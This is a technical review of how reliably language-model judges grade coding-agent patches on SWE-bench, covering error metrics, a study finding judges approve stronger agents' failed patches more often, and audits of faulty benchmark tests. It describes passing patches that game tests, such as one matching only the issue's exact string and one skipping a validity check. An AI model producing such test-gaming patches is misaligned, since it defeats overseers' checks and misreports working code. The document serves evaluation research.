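# The reliability of language-model judges of coding-agent patches, and the case for independent human review

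## How patches are graded, and how a judge's errors are counted

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work in a code repository (the files and history of a software project). It searches the code, edits files, runs commands and then submits a patch, a set of edits meant to solve a reported problem. Experienced developers can check whether the patch solves the problem, but they do so slowly. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it takes. Automated tests can also check the patch, where a project has them. Increasingly, teams use another language model, called a judge, to do the checking.

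A judge can err by approving a patch that fails or rejecting one that works. Counting these errors requires a reference label, which is an outcome determined by another method and used to check the judge's verdict. Much of the research on judges of coding agents takes its reference labels from one benchmark, SWE-bench, and a smaller set of tasks drawn from it.

### From issue to grade

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the SWE-bench benchmark from the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. GitHub users open issues to report bugs or request features. A developer may respond with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests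 before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

One task comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error about a variable that had no value. The agent receives the text of this issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It has to find the function, work out when the variable is left unset, edit the file and submit.

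A grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the maintainers' own fix and must now pass. For the sympy task, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows the test line that the original developer added, which checks that `kernS` returns 2x/(x−1) when given the string from the issue. The second group passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against patches that fix one fault and cause another. The median task has 51 tests in this second group. The issue counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. An agent's resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves.

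In the first experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Later gains came from better models and better scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on an easier subset ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. A resolve rate therefore measures the model and scaffold together. SWE-bench's public leaderboard includes systems ranging from simple agent loops to ones that make several attempts and review them.

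Most studies of judges use the SWE-bench Verified subset. To create it, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers on each. OpenAI dropped a task if any one of the three found the issue text seriously vague, thought the tests would reject valid solutions, or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became the Verified set. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour, so studies that use Verified mostly show how judges perform on short fixes.

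OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark: the screening missed some faulty tests, and leading models have seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. Training exposure also affects judges, since a model that has memorized the maintainers' fix has an advantage in grading that it would not have on code it hasn't seen.

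### What a judge does instead

Unlike tests, which execute the patched program, the simplest kind of judge only reads. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the full prompt for such a patch-only judge. The judge receives the repository name, the issue text and the patch. It returns a rationale of two to five sentences, a verdict of "resolved" or "not resolved", and a probability between 0 and 1 that the patch resolves the issue. The prompt defines a good patch as one that fixes the problem in the way the maintainers would expect, would pass the tests for the issue, and leaves existing functionality working.

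In the sympy case, the judge would see only the complaint about `kernS` and the edited lines, with perhaps a few lines around them, and would have to infer what the function now returns. It cannot run the function, open the file to see what else calls it, or look at the test. Li also withheld the agent's name and the agent's summary of its work.

Other designs supply more. He and colleagues define a judge generally as a model that takes an item, a set of criteria and, optionally, a reference, and returns a result, possibly with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For patches, the additions are mainly these:

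- The reference fix, which is the patch that the maintainers merged. Li gave it to a separate checking model, along with the maintainers' test changes. It exists only where somebody has already solved the problem, so a judge that depends on it is of no use on a new issue.
- A rubric for the particular bug. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), a model drafts the rubric and human experts refine it once per bug.
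- The trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps. The judge that Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained reads all of it before answering yes or no.
- The repository itself. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, let their judge search the code with read-only commands, to find out for instance whether the failing behaviour ever reaches the function that the patch changed. Their judge also receives the reference fix.

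Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Shum and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both compute this score from the model's uncertainty about its answer. Before answering, the model assigns a number to each possible word. If *y* is the number for "yes" and *n* the number for "no", the score is exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)), which lies between 0 and 1. The judge's user then picks a cut-off for accepting patches. A higher cut-off accepts fewer bad patches but rejects more good ones.

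### Where judges are used

The most obvious reason to use a judge is that there are no tests to run. Zeng and colleagues note that many private, corporate and older codebases lack an adequate test suite, or an environment that can reliably rebuild and run the program. He and colleagues observe that good test cases are hard to write for some jobs, such as training a model or collecting data from websites. Even where tests exist, each repository needs its own installation with the right software versions. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) states that grading without execution is lightweight but can be less reliable, and that it sometimes responds to surface features such as style rather than to what the code does.

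Some systems use a judge to choose among several patches for the same issue. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists several, including SpecRover, which has a "selection agent", and Emergent E1, which has a "patch adjudicator". The gains can be large. Shum and colleagues raised the resolve rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max on Verified from 67.0% to 74.6% by using SWE-RM to choose the patches.

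A judge can also supply the reward in training, so that the agent learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which tests the repair of machine-learning code with planted bugs, uses a fast model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to supply the reward and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 for offline reviews of whole repositories. Training requires a judge to be accurate on more attempts than picking the best one does. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their judge that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as a reward, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. Picking the best attempt only requires the top of the ranking to be right, but training uses the score of every attempt, including the many failures.

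Companies also use judges to filter patches before human review. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) describes a repair system at Google that discards patches a validation step rates as unlikely to be correct, so that developers see less noise. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), a judge labels each patch acceptable or unacceptable, and only the acceptable ones go on to code review. A wrong approval wastes some of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer may still catch the fault.

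Release decisions have no such safeguard. A team runs the old and new versions of its agent on the same tasks, has a judge grade both, and ships the new version if it scores higher. As Li explains, this assumes that as long as the judge stays the same, a difference in judged success reflects a difference in actual success. Whether that holds depends on the judge's error rates and on whether they are the same for both versions.

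### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. A judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones. (These are round numbers, close to the typical rates that Li measured for Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge of agents on mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold.)

| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 54 | 26 | 80 |
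| Judge rejects | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that the judge approves, here 26 of 40, or 65%. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct patches that the judge rejects, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Precision is the share of approved patches that are correct, here 54 of 80, or 67.5%.

A judge that approved all 100 patches would have a precision of 60%, so this judge's precision is only 7.5 points better than approving everything. The Youden index shows this weakness more clearly. It is the acceptance rate on correct patches minus the acceptance rate on wrong ones, which here is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25. A perfect judge has an index of 1, while a judge that approves everything or flips a coin has an index of 0. The index is also how much the expected number of approvals rises when the agent produces one more correct patch in place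 of a wrong one, which here is only a quarter of an approval.

Precision also depends on the share of patches that were good to begin with. For *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, human engineers labelled 244 agent patches and found 57 acceptable. The judge from the table would approve about 51 of those 57 and about 122 of the other 187, for a precision of roughly 30%. Its false-acceptance rate, false-rejection rate and Youden index are unchanged, and only the share of acceptable patches is different.

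For the same reason, precision on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad patches is a poor guide to precision in use. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), for example, keeps one passing and one failing patch for every issue. Zeng and colleagues also test on a balanced set, but they report the AUC, which does not depend on the balance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

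Error rates are also imprecise when they are measured on few cases, and strong agents produce few failed patches. The best of the 35 agents in Li's main comparison resolved 77.6% of 250 Verified issues, which leaves 56 failed patches. If a judge approves 65% of those, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

### Three standards of success

The table depends on knowing which 60 patches are correct, but "correct" can mean that the tests pass, that the program now behaves as it should, or that a maintainer would merge the change. A patch can meet one of these standards and fail another.

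In the `kernS` example, a patch that recognised the exact string in the issue and returned the expected answer could pass the new test while the function still crashed on similar inputs. It would meet the first standard but not the second. Tests from a pull request can also be too strict, as OpenAI has explained, because their writers meant them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. A patch that behaves correctly can then fail because of the wording of a message that the issue never mentioned.

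Maintainers need code to behave correctly, but also to be readable, fit the rest of the project and not create work later. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* gives the example of a patch that works but uses outdated libraries. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches on Verified from agents released between mid-2024 and mid or late 2025. Unlike human contributors, those agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

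What counts as a judge's error depends on the standard used to grade the patch. If a judge approves a sound patch that an over-strict test rejects, the approval is a false acceptance when graded by the tests but correct when graded by the patch's behaviour. If the judge rejects a clumsy patch that works, this is a false rejection when graded by the tests, though a maintainer might agree with the judge. Li's prompt can lead to such disagreements because it mentions the maintainers' expectations, the tests and working functionality in one sentence, while the reference label is based only on the tests. Li therefore treats test results as a reference standard and not as the truth. In Li's figures, a false acceptance is the approval of a patch that failed its tests, even if an engineer would have approved it too.

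## How often judges approve patches that fail the tests

In a September 2026 study, Li measured the false-acceptance rates of three judges across 35 coding agents. The patches came from SWE-bench's public leaderboard, which held 48 submissions made with mini-SWE-agent. Li kept the 35 that had a recorded outcome for all 500 Verified issues, a resolve rate within a point of the published one, and public patches for at least 95% of the sampled issues. All 35 agents use some version of mini-SWE-agent, so they differ mainly in their underlying model. The models range from o3 and Devstral Small to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

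Li drew 250 Verified issues at random, stratified by repository, and kept them separate from 40 others used to try out the prompt. The agents had produced 8,750 patches for the 250 issues, and the share that passed the tests ranged from 20.0% to 77.6% across agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol each judged every patch once, using the patch-only prompt. Seven requests to Gemini kept failing, which left 8,743 patches with a verdict from all three judges.

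| Judge | Median false-acceptance rate | Lowest and highest agent | Median false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

Each median is the rate for the middle agent of the 35. For that agent, Gemini and GPT-5 mini approved about two-thirds of the patches that had failed their tests. GPT-6 Sol rejected about 26 percentage points more of the failed patches than the other two judges did, but also rejected 9 to 13 points more of the good ones. All three judges rejected all 271 empty patches in the sample, which count as failures, so the overall false-acceptance rates for failed patches that contain code are somewhat higher than the table suggests.

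The third column matters at least as much as the medians. GPT-6 Sol approved 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's, so its median of 40% poorly predicts its error rate on any particular agent's patches. Some of that spread is noise, because strong agents produce few failed patches, but much of it is systematic.

### Comparing agents on the same issue

Raw false-acceptance rates reflect both which agent wrote the patch and which issues that agent failed. A strong agent fails mostly on issues that nearly all agents fail, while a weak agent also fails on easy ones. Li found that the false-acceptance rate was 38 to 48 percentage points higher, depending on the judge, on issues no other agent had solved than on issues every other agent had solved. A strong agent would therefore have a higher raw rate even if the judge treated its patches the same as other agents' patches.

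Li's remedy is a task-conditioned contrast, which compares agents only within an issue. Take an agent A and an issue it failed. Suppose that ten other agents also failed that issue, and that the judge approved four of their ten patches. If the judge approved A's patch as well, A scores 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 on this issue. If the judge rejected it, A scores 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. The contrast is the average of these scores over all the issues where such a comparison is possible, with every issue counting equally. In symbols, with *z* equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, it is

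contrast(A) = average over issues of [ *z*(A) − mean *z*(other agents that also failed the issue) ].

A contrast of +0.15 means that the judge approves A's failed patches 15 percentage points more often than other agents' failed patches on the same issues. The same calculation on the issues that A solved, comparing its successful patches with other agents' successful patches, gives a contrast for successes. Subtracting the contrast for failures from the contrast for successes gives a contrast in the Youden index. If it is negative, the judge is worse at telling successful patches from failed ones for A than for other agents.

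### Stronger agents' failures win more approvals

In an earlier analysis of four web-browsing agents, Li noticed that judges approved the best agent's failures most often. Before reading any verdict on the SWE-bench patches, Li predicted in writing that false acceptance would be higher and the Youden index lower for agents with higher resolve rates.

The test uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the 35 agents by resolve rate with their order by false-acceptance contrast. Identical orders give +1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1. The correlation averaged +0.819 over the three judges. When Li randomly reassigned the resolve rates among the agents, correlations this strong almost never appeared (p = 0.0001). The judges' false-acceptance contrast was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

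Judges also approved a larger share of correct patches from stronger agents, but this increase was smaller than the one for failing patches. The Youden contrast, which is the difference between the two approval rates, therefore fell as agents improved, and its correlation with agent strength averaged −0.747. So a judge's verdict is less informative about whether a patch works when the patch comes from a stronger agent.

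The mix of issues seems to explain little of the correlation between an agent's resolve rate and its false-acceptance rate. For the three judges, that correlation was between 0.85 and 0.90 without conditioning and between 0.76 and 0.87 with it.

Each agent's contrast is averaged over a different set of issues, so Li then checked whether the mix of issues could still be affecting the result. For each judge and issue, the check randomly shuffles the verdicts among the failed patches, and separately among the successful ones. If twelve agents failed an issue and the judge approved seven of their patches, seven of the twelve still receive an approval, but which seven is random. Every agent keeps its resolve rate and its list of failed issues, and every issue stays as hard to judge as before. The shuffle removes only the link between the verdict and the agent that wrote the patch.

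The correlations disappeared after shuffling, but would have remained if the mix of issues had produced them. Over 200 shuffles, the correlation with false acceptance averaged −0.001 and the correlation with the Youden index averaged +0.004. No shuffle gave a result as extreme as the real data. In a related test with 9,999 shuffles per judge, none produced as much variation between agents as the real verdicts had.

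That leaves the strong agents' failed patches, or the labels on them, as possible sources of the gradient. If tests wrongly fail good patches more often for strong agents, the labels would explain part of the gradient, but Li had another model re-examine a sample and found no such trend. Strong agents' failed patches may also come closer to working than weak agents' do. In *TensorBench*, a benchmark built on one compiler project, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) found that 68.6% of the failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 90% of the tests the agent had written. For the weakest agent they tested, which ran on Qwen3-Coder, 56.8% of failed runs had either no new tests or none that passed.

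The same pattern appears outside coding agents. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well models check other models' answers to questions in three domains. The checkers accepted nearly all correct answers, whichever model wrote them, but caught a smaller share of the wrong ones when a stronger model wrote them. This held for nearly all the checkers.

Li's data cannot settle whether the gradient continues for the stronger agents released since.

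### The OpenHands follow-up

The results so far all come from one scaffold. After finishing the main study, Li ran the same three judges, with the same prompt, on eight public submissions built with OpenHands, another open-source scaffold. These submissions resolved between 50% and 73% of the issues. Li fixed the plan for this follow-up after seeing the main study's results but before reading any of the new verdicts. The follow-up covered 1,981 patches that all three judges graded. The table gives the rank correlations between resolve rate and each contrast for both sets of agents.

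| Judge | mini-SWE-agent: false acceptance | mini-SWE-agent: Youden index | OpenHands: false acceptance | OpenHands: Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.827 | −0.783 | +0.905 | −0.976 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.764 | −0.718 | +0.976 | −0.952 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.865 | −0.741 | +0.952 | −0.881 |
| Mean | +0.819 | −0.747 | +0.944 | −0.937 |

Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight resolve rates to the eight agents, only 4 give a mean correlation with false acceptance as extreme as the observed +0.944, and only 16 give a mean correlation with the Youden index as extreme as the observed −0.937. Leaving out each of the eight submissions in turn keeps the mean correlation with false acceptance between +0.917 and +0.964, so the result does not depend on one unusual submission.

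The correlations are higher for OpenHands, but the effect is about the same size as in the main study, with a gap of 18 to 28 percentage points between the top four and bottom four agents. A rank correlation measures how consistent the ordering is, and a high one is easier to get with eight data points than with 35.

The follow-up shows that the gradient also appears with agents other than mini-SWE-agent. It is weaker evidence that the gradient would appear on other tasks, because Li reused the same 250 issues. Any peculiarity of those issues, such as faulty tests or fixes that the judges memorized in training, would be common to both sets of agents. The eight configurations also date from October 2024 to August 2025 and differ in model, in how much computation they spent on an issue, and in whether a critic model took part. One artifact labelled as coming from a 30-billion-parameter model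 names a 480-billion-parameter model inside. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of resolve rate from the effects of these other differences.

Li also ran the judges on one submission from Agentless, a third system, which resolved 40.4% of its issues. Of the patches that failed the tests, GPT-6 Sol approved 10.3%, Gemini 28.8% and GPT-5 mini 49.3%. These rates are what one would expect for a fairly weak agent, but one submission is not enough to show that approval rates vary with an agent's strength.

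### How far the numbers can be trusted

The judges sometimes give a different verdict when shown the same patch again. Alongside the follow-up, Li resubmitted 100 of the original patches, half successes and half failures, with the same prompt. GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 86 of them, GPT-6 Sol on 87 and Gemini on 91. Some of the changed verdicts will be due to chance, since a model's answers vary between identical requests, and some may come from changes the providers made to the models in between. Random changes make the error rates less precise but would not produce a trend that follows agent capability. They matter more to a team that relies on one verdict about one patch.

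The study's only author, Li, kept the plan, the code and the judges' outputs private, so nobody else can fully check the study yet. According to the private repository's history, Li wrote the plan before sending the judge requests, but no public registry recorded it at the time. Li published a long and candid log of deviations, which helps, but readers still have to take the order of events on trust.

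Li planned to use a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but an outage stopped it after it had graded 7,653 of the 8,750 patches. Li removed it from the main analysis before reading any of the SWE-bench verdicts. On the patches it graded, its errors also varied with the agent, so excluding it reduces the evidence but doesn't hide a conflicting result.

GPT-6 Sol was a judge in the study and, by Li's own account, also helped substantially with the literature review, design, code, analysis and writing. The gradient is about as strong for Gemini, a competitor's model, so the finding does not depend on GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. However, a mistake in the analysis code would affect the results for every judge.

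The judges could not run code, so the rates apply only to judgments made by reading a patch. The gradient with agent capability is only an association, because stronger agents also differ from weaker ones in release date, training data and coding style, and Li did not vary capability while holding these fixed. To check the test-based labels, Li prepared 489 patches for two people to grade blind, but neither had started when the paper appeared.

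### Earlier judges that only read

*Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check with models from 2024. The judge was Claude 3 Opus, and the patches came from Factory Code Droid, an agent that resolved 31% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of small fixes. Given only the issue and the patch, the judge approved 93.6% of the successful patches, but only 31.9% of all the patches it approved were successful. It judged 35.3% of the patches correctly.

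They did not report a false-acceptance rate, but it can be calculated from those three numbers. Let *p* be the share of patches that were successful. The judge approved 0.936*p* good patches, and these made up 31.9% of its approvals, so it also approved 0.936*p* × 0.681/0.319 ≈ 2.0*p* bad ones. Its correct verdicts are the good patches it approved plus the bad ones it rejected, so 0.936*p* + (1 − *p* − 2.0*p*) = 0.353. Solving this gives *p* ≈ 0.31, which matches the agent's resolve rate. About 69% of all patches were therefore bad, and about 63% were bad but approved, which gives a false-acceptance rate of about 91%. The judge's Youden index was about 0.02, so its verdicts were close to worthless. Adding developers' hints about how to solve the issue lowered false acceptance to about 73% and acceptance of good patches to 84%.

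This judge had essentially the same information as Li's judges but did much worse at judging patches from an agent weaker than most of Li's. The most likely reason is that judges improved a good deal between 2024 and 2026, although the issues and prompts also differed.

A second judge in the same paper had a much better headline result, an F1 score of 91.6%. Yadavally and colleagues showed it the hidden tests one at a time and asked whether each would pass. F1 combines precision with the acceptance rate on successes, but it does not count how many failures the judge correctly rejects. About 85% of the tests passed, so a judge that answered "pass" every time would score an F1 of 92%. The paper's judge recognised only about one failing test in ten.

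To grade whole patches, Yadavally and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the judge expected every test to pass. They report an F1 of 82.1%, compared with 47.6% for the judge that saw only the issue. This comparison is unreliable because the same backward calculation as before gives a 69% success rate for the patches behind the first score and 31% for those behind the second, although both scores are supposed to describe the same agent. Approving every patch in a set with 69% successes would give an F1 of 82%.

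Studies of purpose-trained judges seldom report a false-acceptance rate. Shum and colleagues compare SWE-RM with other trained judges on AUC, how well scores match actual success rates, and how well each judge picks the best of 32 attempts. SWE-RM led on all three, but none of these measures gives a false-acceptance rate, which depends on the score chosen as the cut-off for accepting a patch.

### Judges that can search the repository

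In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the judges more to read. The judges were agents that could search the whole repository but not run anything, and they had to predict whether patches for issues from SWE-bench-Live, a newer benchmark, would pass. They were scored by F1 for rejections, which is high only if a judge rejects most of the failed patches and most of its rejections are right. A plain agent scored 0.256 using the model GLM-5 and 0.032 using Qwen3-Next-80B. With a score of 0.032, the judge either missed nearly all the failures or was wrong in nearly all its rejections. F1 alone is not enough to tell which, or to calculate a false-acceptance rate, but the judge is not a usable filter in either case. When the software around the model required it to record evidence before giving a verdict, the scores rose to 0.543 and 0.496.

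Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, got better results on a narrower question. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 two similar-looking patches for the same issue and asked whether both would have the same test outcome. The model could read the repository and the tests but could not run the tests. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, it was right 78.2% of the time, and 88.8% when it had to reason in a fixed, step-by-step format. Guessing would give 50%. This suggests that a judge can assess patches usefully by reading code, though here the tests showed exactly what a patch had to do. In some of its mistakes, the judge declared two patches equivalent when only one passed, typically because it had not followed every path through the code.

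### A study that found the opposite error

Some judges lean towards rejection. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on three collections of short, self-contained programming problems: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The models judged whether code met its description, without running tests. They often rejected correct code, even when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and the problem became severe when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. False acceptance was often the smaller problem, though some models approved many faulty programs from QuixBugs.

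The prompt alone is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. Li's judges also had to write a short explanation before their verdict, yet in two cases out of three they approved most of the patches that failed. The studies differ more in the material being judged. A short function and its description contain everything needed to find a fault, and a model that looks for faults may well invent some. A patch shows a few changed lines from a large project, and the code that would reveal the problem is often outside the patch. If this explanation is right, whether a judge tends to approve bad code or reject good code depends on how much of the relevant code it can see, and results from small programming problems are weak evidence of how it will judge patches to large repositories.

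### Judges that can run code

Judges of security patches can be much more accurate when they see the results of running the program. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes attacks, a sandbox runs them against the patched program, and a second model judges the record. GPT-5.2 reached 88.0% accuracy when judging these records and 61.2% when judging the source code. Judging a record is easier because the judge only has to decide whether one observed run broke a security requirement. The approach also depends on the first model proposing the right attack.

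The gain looks smaller for ordinary bug fixes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python web framework. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI to review every code push. The reviewers could read the repository, run commands and write their own tests, but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. The authors publicly registered their hypotheses for the largest model, Opus, before the main run.

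All three models approved fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low. Opus approved 67% of wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high, Sonnet 65% and 49%, and Haiku 78% and 51%. False rejection rates ranged from 6% to 20% across the nine combinations of model and effort. As in Li's study, the reviewers accepted wrong patches at a higher rate than they rejected correct ones, even though these reviewers could run the code. With 55 wrong patches in the sample, each false-acceptance rate has a margin of error of around 13 points.

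The two sets of rates are not directly comparable, because "wrong" means something different in each. Every patch that Shen and colleagues used had passed the Verified tests, and they counted a patch as wrong mainly when it failed a stronger set of tests written later. Li would have labelled all of these subtle failures successes, and would have counted a judge's rejection of one as a false rejection. The stronger tests may also be too strict. In a later check, a model classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing a test for behaviour that the issue did not clearly specify, so some of the reviewers' false acceptances may have been correct.

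## When the tests are wrong instead of the judge

Li counts every disagreement between a judge and the tests against the judge, even though the tests are sometimes wrong. Over-strict tests make a judge look too lenient, while weak tests hide some of its real mistakes. Li's rates could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which kind of bad test is more common.

### Tests that require unstated details

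Pylint, a Python code checker, includes pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams. The task pylint-4551 comes from an issue in which a user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and their new tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. An agent could make pyreverse read type hints correctly, put the code in a function with another name, and still fail, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. A judge comparing that patch with the issue ought to approve it, and Li's method would record a false acceptance.

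Tests can also cover work that nobody asked the agent to do. The task sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three issues with one function, `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

Both examples come from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of Verified. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, like the function name in pylint. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out, as in sympy. A further 5.1%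 had other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 Verified problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3 struggled with them, and tests that reject correct solutions make a problem look difficult. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of Verified's 500. It did not examine the other 362, which are probably less prone to over-strict tests, since o3 passed them reliably, but their tests could still check too little.

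For studies of judges, however, the hard problems matter most, because they produce most of the failed patches. Well over 16.4% of a strong agent's failures may therefore be on faulty problems. This might also help explain why Li's judges approved failed patches much more often on issues that no other agent had solved, since the tests for some of those issues may have rejected correct patches from several agents.

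An agent can pass an over-strict test if it has memorized the maintainers' fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's later history. On a task like this, the tests partly measure recall of the name, so a failure is weak evidence that the patch doesn't work.

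### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, also drawn from the history of real projects. In July 2026, after a second audit, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

This time the audit began with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had investigator agents explore each flagged task's repository, run its tests and study the failed attempts, with a researcher making the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the fault categories from the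 agent review in 74% of cases.

The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review did so in 4.1%. One likely reason is that an over-strict test is easy to notice when a sound patch fails it, while noticing a weak test requires thinking of a case nobody tested.

The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their first opinion. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

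### Tests that check too little

Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, has a function called `PolyFit` that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. In the issue behind seaborn-3010, a user asked for the function to handle missing values. An agent from IBM submitted a patch that removes the missing values from each list separately and raises an error if the lists then differ in length. The maintainers' test covers only data with values missing from both *x* and *y*, and the shortened lists are equal in length, so the patch passes. If a value is missing only from *x*, the lengths differ and the function raises an error, which is the sort of failure the user wanted fixed.

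In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for inadequate tests by having GPT-4o write additional ones. They ran the new tests on both the maintainers' fix and the agent's patch, and two of the authors examined any difference in the results. They found 26 Verified tasks whose original tests were inadequate. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tests, 92 (15.7%) failed the added ones.

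They also found errors in the program that reads the test results. For example, when a test's name ran over two lines in the log, the program could record the wrong name. Correcting these errors exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified that had counted as passes. With both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents changed rank, although scores near the top changed little. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the agent that had been second.

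Yu and Zhu's team could find a weak test only if an agent had already submitted a patch that passed it and GPT-4o thought of the missing case. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took a broader approach in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, collecting all 877 passing patches on Verified from three agents: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and a 2024 version of OpenHands.

First, they ran each project's full test suite. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the maintainers changed in their fix, so a patch can break something elsewhere without failing. Running the full suite showed that 68 of the 877 patches, or 7.8%, were wrong.

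Wang and colleagues next used a model to write tests that would pass with the maintainers' fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. They found such tests for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A difference in behaviour alone does not make a patch wrong, because an issue often allows more than one behaviour. They inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. For the other 51, the issue and the repository did not contain enough information to decide.

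One of the 22 was a patch for sympy-22714. When the user had switched off automatic evaluation, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the reported error, but it also made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the 77 inspected patches that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that this raised the agents' resolve rates by about 6 percentage points. The estimate applies the sample's 28.6% error rate to all 260 patches and adds 23 that only the full tests had caught. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that this depends on the sample being representative. The undecided patches matter even more, because the estimate counts none of them as wrong. If all of them were, the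 share would be about 31%.

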